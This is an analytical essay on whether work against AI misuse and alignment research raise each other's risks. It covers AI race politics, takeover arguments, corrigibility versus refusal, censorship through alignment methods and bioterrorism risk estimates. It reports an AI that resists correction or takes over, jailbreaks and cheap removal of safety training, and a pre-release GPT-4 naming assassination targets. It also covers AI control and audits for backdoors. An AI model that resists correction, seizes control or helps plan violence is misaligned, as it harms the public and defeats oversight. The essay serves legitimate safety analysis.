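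The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift in American policy that fits Campos's argument well. In 2021 and 2022, the concern was preventing misuse of advanced AI in general. It then "morphed" into concern that China, as an authoritarian state, would misuse AI, which led to a policy of helping American companies pursue AGI while holding China back. This is one magazine's reading of the history, but in that reading, a worry about misuse became a reason to go faster.

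It is harder to say how much of the speed comes from that worry. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". A government that wanted power for its own sake could say the same things. Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million defence deal for Scale. Some forum writers say that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely owe their existence to founders who feared somebody else would get AGI first. If so, fear of rivals mattered a lot at the beginning, but with this much money at stake, the companies might not slow down now even if the fear went away.

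### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, a developer who looks much like the one in Campos's argument, asked everybody to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons, both about losing control. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that development could outpace anyone's ability to understand them. He also worried, after the Hugging Face attack, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed evaluators inside every leading company, limits on unchecked progress coordinated among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

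Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which anyone who fears a rival's misuse must want maximum speed. Amodei fears such misuse as much as ever, but his fear of misalignment still changed his advice.

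Amodei's fear of rivals does limit how much he is willing to slow down. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as the American lead over China allows, since beyond that point Chinese projects would move ahead. In November he again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and partly because of AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. In September, the only step Anthropic committed to alone was letting evaluators in, which doesn't by itself slow development. Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking his company public.

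The US government rejected the slowdown on competitive grounds. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction is understandable, because the plan pairs a slowdown with chip controls meant to widen the American lead.

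The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* analyses the dispute using a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. Whether they race depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one situation, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei wants to deal with this by cutting off the laggard's supply of chips. In the model, the situation ends when the laggard raises its estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. Talk of winning everything, like Trump's, does the most to reduce the room for agreement.

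If real governments behave like the players in this model, the risk that people emphasize can affect what governments do. Stressing what a rival could do with AI makes winning the race look more valuable, while stressing loss of control makes racing look more dangerous. The model is simple and its players aren't real governments, but it supports Campos on this point.

### Does fearing a rival justify going faster?

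Someone can accept that a rival would misuse AGI and still deny that racing is the right response, partly because it isn't obvious what a lead provides. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. AI systems powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant are also the ones most likely to escape the winner's control, and Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control them.

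The United States might not lose its lead by slowing down, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts American laboratories' computing power at about 16 times that of Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is six or seven months, largely because of what ChinaTalk calls drafting, in which Chinese companies train on American models' outputs and buy training data cheaply months after the Americans paid full price for it. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated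 AI research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are rough. The figure for distillation is based on little evidence, and a long halt would have different effects from a delay of a few months. Still, the estimates suggest that a government worried about Chinese misuse could slow down a fair amount before that worry became a good reason not to.

The remaining claim is that racing takes time away from alignment. Anthropic grants much of it, saying that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its answer is to get well ahead, since a large lead could leave time for safety work later. That could work if the leader does slow down at the critical moment. A pause in 2023 made little sense to Amodei, because studying alignment in the models of that period would have been like studying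 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

If he is right, haste in 2023 did less harm than Campos feared, but haste in 2026 does a great deal. Even so, a lead helps alignment only if someone uses the extra time to work on it. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, said that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than humans while "underinvesting in safety".

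### A worry can do harm and still be correct

Suppose Campos is right at every step, and talk of Chinese repression does make American companies go faster. That would show that the talk has bad effects, but not whether the Chinese government would use AI for repression, which depends on what that government wants and what the models can do. In the notation of the first section, the argument gives a reason to think that $h$, the harm done by effort on misuse, is above zero for some kinds of effort, but no reason to revise estimates of the probability or severity of misuse. How to weigh a measure that reduces one risk and raises the other is a later question, and any answer has to avoid understating either risk.

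The bad effects of warning about misuse are still a reason to say less about it, up to a point. Nobody can mention every danger in every meeting, and choosing which one to stress isn't lying. If a researcher expects a senator to hear "China will use this for repression" as a reason to speed up AI development, she can reasonably open with something else.

A policy of keeping quiet is much harder to defend. It probably wouldn't work, because the politicians most eager to race already worry about China without prompting from safety researchers. It would also keep information from people who could use it, such as officials deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

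The damage to trust might be worse. Many people already suspect that warnings about AI are tactical. Alberto lists "marketing ploy" among the ways people read Amodei's essay. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that people on the left who distrusted the AI industry also distrusted safety researchers for a long time, because they saw them as members of the same Silicon Valley tribe. If it came out that those researchers had played down bioterrorism to manage the public's reaction, there would be some evidence for Trump's talk of a conspiracy, and people would have good reason to doubt what the researchers say about misalignment.

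The opposite temptation is to exaggerate the risk of misalignment to scare developers out of racing. In the comments on Campos's post, Greg Colbourn proposed telling developers that the race is suicidal. Christiano refused, because he didn't find that level of confidence credible and didn't want to be associated with it. He thought a 10 percent chance of takeover was already far more than society should let a company impose on it, and said he would want the risk below 1 percent. Colbourn could honestly call the race suicidal because he put the risk at 50 percent or more, but the case against racing is strong enough at 10 percent that Christiano didn't need to make a claim he didn't believe.

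A warning about misuse can also include a reason not to respond by racing. Someone who tells a senator that China may use AI for repression can add that Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones, and that a moderate slowdown would probably leave the United States ahead.

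## Does better alignment make misuse more likely?

Campos worried that effort against misuse makes misalignment worse, but alignment research may also make misuse worse. If nobody can get an AI system to do what they want, a would-be dictator can't either, and researchers who solve that problem solve it for him too. In the notation of the first section, alignment research would then have its own $h$, the expected loss it adds by making misuse easier. A funder would have to subtract that loss before comparing alignment research with anything else.

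Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the "AGI alignment dilemma". They define AGI as a system that beats humans at virtually all intellectual work, pursues goals, and could dominate humanity if it tried, which is more powerful than what Google DeepMind means by the term. Such a system may take over if its goals differ from the ones its designers intended. If it has the intended goals, the people it serves hold the same power and may use it to rule everyone else. Both risks depend on AGI being able to overpower humanity, so someone who thinks it could do so for its own reasons should also think it could do so on a person's orders.

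They consider two objections to the takeover half. First, Sharadin argues that a moderate amount of power usually serves a goal about as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for a vastly superior system, and that an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, unlike the goal of having fun tonight, can always use more resources. The second objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits triggered by circumstances, rather than a single goal. They answer that anything worth calling AGI could plan, and so would notice that power is useful. These replies are reasonable but not conclusive, and the two philosophers concede that a system with closed-ended goals, or one that runs on habits, might be misaligned and still fairly unlikely to take over. There may therefore be ways to make takeover less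 likely that don't give anybody more control.

### A system that serves everybody

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take from Simon Friederich a simple argument that better alignment makes misuse more likely. Complete alignment means that an AGI tries to carry out its operators' wishes, good or bad. Some operators will want to dominate other people, and an aligned AGI will help them.

The claim that better alignment makes misuse more likely isn't quite true by definition, because it assumes that the system serves its operators. Call the group whose goals the system serves its alignment target, $A$. If $A$ is a company's board, everyone outside the board is at risk, because the system gives their interests no weight. If $A$ includes every being whose interests matter morally, alignment with $A$ wouldn't by itself let anyone use the system against others.

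This answers the argument from definitions well but otherwise offers little reassurance. The members of such a large group disagree about nearly everything, so somebody has to decide how the system should settle their disagreements, and that person has a lot of power. Somebody also has to train the system, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can retrain it can replace $A$ with a target of their own, so even the people it originally served are exposed to misuse.

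Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might share human goals closely enough that it never tries to take over, yet follow orders too loosely for anyone to use it in a long conspiracy. Worse, a system might obey its user just well enough to commit one atrocity, which could be catastrophic if the system is very powerful, and still take over later.

How long alignment lasts also matters. A statically aligned system has the goals its target has now, while a dynamically aligned system updates its goals as the target's change. A dictator would much prefer a dynamically aligned system, because seizing and holding a country takes years and he will revise his plan many times. A statically aligned system would gradually stop serving him as his goals changed. It would also be acting on goals that no living person had, which is misalignment again.

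So the trade-off is not a logical necessity, and its size depends on which techniques people use and who gets hold of them.

### What the techniques do, and for whom

Developers shape the behavior of most chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then trains the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers usually want the result to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to criminals, who want relevant and accurate answers. Training for harmlessness makes it less useful to them, but anyone who can chat with the model can try to get around that training with a jailbreak. To retrain the model for their own purposes with the same technique, a person needs more access, at least a service that lets customers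 fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples).

Constitutional AI replaces the human raters with a model that judges answers by a written list of principles. Its developers acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note. Training a model this way requires much the same access as training it with human feedback, but less labour. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, observes that a company can rewrite its guidelines more easily than it can collect a new set of human preferences.

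Researchers can also edit a model's internal representations. For example, they can find the pattern of activity associated with honesty and strengthen it while the model runs. They can just as easily weaken it, or adjust a tendency to seek power in either direction. For now, only developers, people who steal a model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight one can do this, because it requires access to the model's internals.

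Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. If it succeeded fully, jailbreaks would stop working. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct route from this work to a misuse catastrophe, because it doesn't change the model's goals. But they say that a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. One could add that a robust model would also be useful to a dictator, since dissidents couldn't persuade it to behave differently.

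These differences in access mostly disappear when a model's weights are public. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites work showing that a few hundred dollars and a consumer-grade computer were enough to remove most of a language model's safety training. The person removing it uses the same kind of method as the developer, further training, but with a different target.

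The case that alignment techniques help misusers rests on this kind of reasoning about a few techniques in a fast-changing field. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques, to the extent that they work, probably make a misuse catastrophe more likely, but they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They don't measure how much more harm a person could do with a model after alignment training than before it.

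Guest and colleagues tell a story about GPT-4 that comes closer to such a comparison. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester who used the version in between posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named targets, with reasons for each. This is only one anecdote, but it shows why "does alignment increase misuse?" is a bad question to ask about a whole training process. Training for helpfulness had made the model more useful for misuse, and the later training for harmlessness was meant to undo that.

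### When the person in charge is the danger

The GPT-4 example also shows that the answer depends on whose intentions define alignment. Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. OpenAI doesn't want its customers to plan murders, so by this definition a model that refuses to help them is more aligned than one that helps. Better alignment in this sense reduces both takeover risk and misuse by customers.

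Alignment stops preventing misuse when the developer, or whoever else the system serves, has bad intentions. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where a principal is someone who delegates work to an agent. A totalitarian government could use its own AI system for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the system more useful for that purpose and less likely to cause an accident that hurts the government, so the government will be more willing to use it.

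Alignment therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of misuse from the first section. It makes it harder for a terrorist to misuse somebody else's closed model, but easier for a president or a chief executive to misuse his own. The distinction is less clear with open weights, because a terrorist who downloads a model and retrains it becomes its principal.

Partly successful alignment can make things worse by making a developer willing to release a system that is still too dangerous. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, since it would suffer too. But it gets most of the profit from a release and bears only part of the risk, so it may accept a risk that is too high for everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn the developer 10 billion dollars and a catastrophe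 would cost it its entire 500 billion. It gains on average at any risk below 2 percent. If the whole world would gain 100 billion from the release and lose 50 trillion in the catastrophe, the world gains on average only at a risk below 0.2 percent. An alignment technique that reduced the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would then make the world worse off, because the developer would release a system it would otherwise have held back. The same reasoning applies to accidents and to misuse by customers.

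Ball and Hackemann describe principals who already use alignment methods for their own ends. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline to answer. About half of the questions it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, and Grok's tone soon changed.

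Ball and Hackemann sort the methods by what a censor would need to use them. Filtering the training data takes enormous computing power and expertise, but it has the deepest effects, since a model can't repeat what it never read. Training a finished model to refuse certain topics takes less of both, and users can sometimes get around it. Hidden instructions and filters that operate while the model is in use need few resources and are easy to change, but their effects are superficial. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a summary of the research from Ball and Hackemann's university, mentions Yi-large, a Chinese model whose answers were reportedly filtered as it produced them.

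This is much firmer evidence than thought experiments about AGI, but the harm is much milder. Censorship doesn't kill millions, and governments censored the internet long before language models existed. Still, the evidence shows that the bad principal problem is real, and that bad principals can also use refusal training, the usual remedy for misuse by terrorists. The same method teaches a model not to discuss building bombs or Tiananmen Square. A government that wanted permanent power would find such censorship valuable. Ball and Hackemann think alignment research prevents serious harm and don't want it to stop, but they want researchers to consider who else will use the results.

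Some of the disagreement about whether alignment helps comes from people using the word for different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that people call alignment. "Task Reliability" means that a system does what its developers want. "Social Judiciousness" means that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, including by helping powerful people get their way at others' expense. "Takeover Avoidance" means that it doesn't pursue undesirable effects in the world, above all control over humans. The Chinese censor's chatbot does well on Task Reliability and badly on Social Judiciousness. Progress on Task Reliability helps a bad principal, but making a system more socially judicious would partly mean getting it not to help him.

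Jha and colleagues find conflicts between these ideals even when no person is acting maliciously. Training a model to make fewer things up protects the people who rely on it, but a more accurate model might also understand its own situation better, which would help it deceive its overseers if it had a reason to. They propose this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it.

### Is alignment unsafe on balance?

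Better alignment could make the world safer overall even if it helps some people misuse AI. The philosophers Inchul Yum and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued about this in relation to one proposal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, recommended building AI agents around a language model. The agent's beliefs, desires and plans are stored in text files in ordinary language, which the model consults to decide what to do. They hope this avoids several familiar failures. Researchers once rewarded a robot for raising the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it turned the brick upside down instead. People could just tell a language agent to stack the bricks. Another system learned to collect keys in a game where keys were scarce, and kept hoarding them when they were plentiful.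 A language agent would have enough common sense to stop. People could also read the agent's plans and notice if it planned something strange.

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, grants that all this would make alignment easier and builds his objection on it:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
2. They therefore make it easier to align AI with intentions likely to harm humanity.
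3. People are therefore more likely to build harmful AI systems, and the harm will probably outweigh the benefit.

Besides terrorists, Yum has in mind mischievous teenagers, careless drunk people, well-meaning supporters of a party with malicious leaders, and governments that build AI weapons because they feel threatened. He adds that people may try to build such systems merely because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that alignment has become easy.

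The first two steps are hard to dispute, because a method that makes an agent follow instructions will work for most instructions, including bad ones. The problem comes at the end of the third step, where Yum infers that more misuse means less safety overall.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a draft reply to Yum, Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious danger and that there may be difficult trade-offs, but thinks Yum weighs the outcomes wrongly. Yum lists good and bad outcomes of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer detection and wider surveillance. Better computer vision would lead to both whether or not anybody solved alignment, so neither counts for or against alignment. An alignment strategy should be judged by the difference it makes compared with a world where AI research goes on without one. Yum's list of bad outcomes also includes advanced bioweapons but leaves out an AI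 takeover, even though the danger of a takeover was the reason for proposing language agents.

Yum says that misaligned systems often do nothing worse than mistranslate a name or merge two photographs. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who worry about misalignment fear a capable agent that competently does something unintended, not blunders like these.

To show that alignment makes the world less safe, then, Yum would need to show that

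$$\Delta p_{\text{misuse}} \times s_{\text{misuse}} > \Delta p_{\text{takeover}} \times s_{\text{takeover}}$$

where $\Delta p_{\text{misuse}}$ is how much alignment raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe, $\Delta p_{\text{takeover}}$ is how much it lowers the probability of takeover, and each $s$ is a severity. Suppose that alignment work cuts the chance of takeover from 10 percent to 6, raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 2 percent to 4, and that both would be equally bad. The total falls from 12 to 10, so the work is worth doing.

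Kirk-Giannini is right about the accounting, but he offers no estimates, so he has shown only that Yum's conclusion doesn't follow, not that it is false. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse more likely, depending on the size of each effect.

With the same invented numbers, misuse made up 2 of 12 points of risk, or about 17 percent, before the alignment work and 4 of 10, or 40 percent, after it. So if alignment research succeeds and does help misusers, misuse deserves more attention from the foundation with ten million dollars. Each advance in alignment also weakens MIRI's argument that no dictator could use a superintelligence because it wouldn't obey him. Anyone who funds alignment expecting it to work can't consistently use that argument to ignore misuse.

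Kirk-Giannini compares a world that adopts an alignment strategy with one where AI research goes on at its normal rate. Michael Nielsen would dispute that baseline, because he argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work changes the rate. Human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and that success helped start a race for superintelligence. He also expects militaries, intelligence agencies and criminals to adapt the same techniques, with far fewer restraints. If so, alignment research brings forward the date when any person or machine has catastrophic power.

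The history of ChatGPT partly supports him, but companies had strong reasons to make their chatbots presentable and would probably have found some way to do it. His point is therefore strongest against alignment work that mainly makes products better. Guest and colleagues advise foundations to look for projects that reduce a lot of risk relative to the usefulness they add, since companies will pay for research that makes AI more useful anyway. They expect public-interest funding for alignment to do a great deal of good if it follows this rule, and they think the problems they describe are manageable.

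### Obedience or refusal

One could try to escape the dilemma by designing a system that refuses harmful orders from everybody, including its owners. That would conflict with corrigibility, which many safety researchers want AI systems to have. People can correct, retrain and shut down a corrigible system, which is useful because nobody expects to get a powerful system's goals right the first time. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can also repurpose such a system. If it always accepts new goals from whoever is in charge, it will also accept them from a dictator.

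To resist a dictator, an AI system has to hold values that he can't override. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI that pursued its goals coherently, including the goal of resisting misuse, would mostly succeed because it would be smarter than the people trying to misuse it. It would presumably be just as good at resisting people trying to correct it, even if its developers had got its values slightly wrong or it had mistaken a legitimate order for a coup.

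The forum essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy has to be incorrigible about protecting it. But a small group of people would still control its training. The author hopes they won't yet be powerful enough to avoid oversight, so that the law could make them train the system in public view and steer it towards valuing democracy. The author admits that it is far from obvious how such laws would work or how to get them passed.

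Developers have so far chosen a middle course, training their models to refuse certain requests from anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resists producing harmful answers even for its own designers. But those designers can retrain it. Written principles have the same weakness. Anthropic's constitutional AI trains a model on a list of principles, and OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to reason about a set of policies before it answers. In both cases the company writes the document, and Ball and Hackemann stress how easily the company can change it. Even if the document told the model to disobey the company, the company could delete that clause. Publishing the document helps somewhat, because outsiders can then compare the model's behaviour with the company's promises, but a company planning a coup could use a private model that follows different rules.

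A model's refusal is worth having even if its owner can remove it. A model could refuse to help plan a coup without resisting retraining, much as an official can refuse an illegal order and still accept being dismissed. The person planning the coup would then have to get the model retrained, which gives the company's internal checks a chance to stop him without giving the AI a reason to fight for control. Deciding whom the AI should obey therefore partly means deciding who inside the company can retrain it.

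As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe, customers pay for assistants that do as they are told. Companies therefore also have an incentive to provide them, even where that weakens protection against misuse.

### Measures that lower both risks

The trade-off comes mainly from techniques that give people finer control over AI, so measures that work in other ways can often avoid it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". Their examples are mostly policies: easing the pressure to race, requiring outside experts to assess a system's risks before release, making developers liable for harm, requiring developers to set out a structured argument that a system is safe, and making sellers of computing power check who their customers are. None of these would help a dictator make an AI obey. They tentatively conclude that the trade-off is a reason to give policy more weight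 relative to narrow technical work.

Among technical approaches, they favour robustness and AI control. AI control means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, and the monitoring involved can also use information about who is using the system and how. They suggest a research programme, "worst-case AI safety", to find ways to make takeover less likely without giving anyone fine-grained control over what a system does. They would also like safety tests to consider misuse by the developer and by anyone who steals the model, not only by customers.

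Jha and colleagues add two measures that serve several of their ideals. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and outside evaluators can check for hidden backdoors and for signs that a model works against human interests. Whether either measure helps depends on who carries it out. Filtering training data is also the most thorough way to censor a model, and Jha and colleagues warn that an auditor may test whether a model can copy itself when the real problem is something else.

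Keeping model weights secure helps prevent both theft and the careless release of unsafe systems. Guest and colleagues recommend it, along with letting the public use powerful models through a website or similar service but not download them. They also suggest that governments limit access to the largest computing clusters, though they acknowledge that this might concentrate power. The same objection applies, to some extent, to anything that keeps AI in fewer hands, because measures that keep terrorists from directing AI systems also leave those who still can with fewer rivals. Open weights let independent researchers study alignment and spread power more widely, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think anybody yet knows which of these effects will be stronger.

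LMU reports that Ball and Hackemann want to check the principals themselves through better tests for censorship and manipulation, and through enough competing AI systems that no company or government controls what people can find out. Nielsen suggests asking, when choosing an AI safety project, whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. This test is crude, and much useful safety work would fail it, because people can study the most advanced models properly only inside the companies that have them.

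Whether there is a serious trade-off depends on who controls the system. For a closed model whose developer wants to prevent harm, there may be none, since the same training makes the model less likely to act against people and less likely to help a poisoner. For a government or company bent on power, the trade-off is almost unavoidable, because the control that protects it from its own AI is also what it needs to use that AI against everyone else. The foundation can therefore fund alignment research without expecting to arm terrorists, as long as the best models stay closed. If it expects the research to succeed, it should also want to fund checks on the people those models will obey.

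## Estimating the probability of catastrophic misuse

Neither of these trade-offs settles how likely a misuse catastrophe is in the first place. Nobody can count past cases, because no terrorist has yet started an epidemic on purpose, so people who want a number break the event into steps and estimate each one. For weak actors, the chain looks roughly like this:

$$p \approx N \times a \times c \times (1 - d)$$

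Here $N$ is the number of groups that want to cause mass harm and have the means to try, $a$ is the chance that any one of them makes an attempt in a given year, $c$ is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, and $d$ is the share of workable attempts that defences stop. AI mostly affects $c$, though a tool that makes attacks easier may also raise $N$ and $a$.

Some invented numbers show how the chain behaves. Suppose there are 20 such groups, each with a 2 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year. A tenth of the attempts would work, and defenders stop half of those, so 5 percent succeed. The yearly probability is 20 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2 percent, which comes to about 10 percent over five years. Now suppose AI triples the number of groups to 60 and doubles the success rate to 10 percent. The probability rises to 12 percent a year and about 47 percent over five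 years. (Multiplying like this slightly overstates the larger probabilities. If the groups act independently, the exact figures are 11 and 45 percent.)

The yearly risk is six times as high in the second case, even though each group is just as reluctant and nine in ten attempts still fail. Because the factors are multiplied, better defenses can also greatly reduce the risk. If defenders stopped 90 percent of workable attempts instead of half, the yearly risk in the second case would fall to 2.4 percent, close to that in the first.

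### How many people would try?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, uses real evidence to apply a chain like this to one narrow scenario. In that scenario, a person acting alone, or a very small group, makes and releases a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti divides potential attackers by education, because a biologist with a doctorate and someone who has never been in a laboratory have very different chances of succeeding.

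| Link | Righetti's estimate for 2025 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough education and money | 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, 200 million others | Population statistics, mostly American, scaled up to the world |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%, 1% and 0.1% of these groups | Disputed expert opinion; trials can help |
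| Would get past practical obstacles and the police | About two thirds of those with doctorates, about a quarter of the rest | Past plots and other kinds of crime |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | Very little; experts disagree |
| A release grows into an epidemic | 20% | Mostly private conversations with experts |

Only the first row is based on direct data. For the third, Righetti uses records of other plots. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, of which 10 succeeded, but plots that were quietly abandoned are less likely to be recorded than those that succeeded.

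The fourth row is closest to a pure guess. Righetti gets about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year from past attempts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The figure is 0.1 if attempts to start an epidemic are about as common as known attempts to kill American presidents. Some of the experts and forecasters he surveyed went as high as 100, so he suspects they misread the question. The public record may also miss most cases. It contains about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use it.

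Very few people probably want an epidemic, because most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as they can, and a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Loners have fewer supporters to worry about, though. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. A single well-publicised attempt at starting an epidemic might inspire copycats, in which case a low average over thirty years would be a poor guide to the next five. However, Covid-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

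Righetti multiplies these estimates together and puts the risk of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. He then imagines AI that enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. With such AI, his estimate rises to about 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed his work and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1 percent without such AI and 0.6 percent with it.

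The number of people able to carry out the attack rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Righetti estimates that, without AI, biologists with doctorates account for about two thirds of the attempts by capable people, because he thinks they are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. AI only doubles their chance of success in the laboratory, and most of the people it newly enables are in groups less likely to try. The increase in how many people could make a virus therefore overstates the increase in risk, although a sevenfold rise is still large.

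### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test the second row of the table by having people attempt laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

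Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The rate was slightly lower with AI, but nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

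The partial results favour AI a little. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pools the tasks puts the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but it is the better guess about the AI's effect.

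Righetti's dangerous scenario requires the success rate among science graduates to rise from 1 percent to 11 percent, a factor of 11. The pooled model's estimate for completing the core tasks is a factor of 1.3, with an upper bound of 2.35. So for novices, the AI models of mid-2025 were probably well short of that scenario.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, and no comparable trial of them seems to have appeared. Its participants also weren't expert AI users. They had four hours of training, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the models to look at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models or more practice could change the result. The participants also received a fully equipped laboratory and the right supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain,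 perhaps with help from AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. The trial included no trained biologists, who account for most attempts in Righetti's chain at the start.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Instead of estimating each step in the chain, others have asked people for the final probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., July 2025) reports a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, the median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

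Most of the participants thought AI wouldn't do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. o3 was also among the models that Hong and colleagues gave their novices, with little visible effect, so the risk may not have reached 1.5 percent a year. The experts seem to have assumed that a model that passes a virologist's written test can also coach a beginner through the practical work, which models mostly couldn't do in mid-2025.

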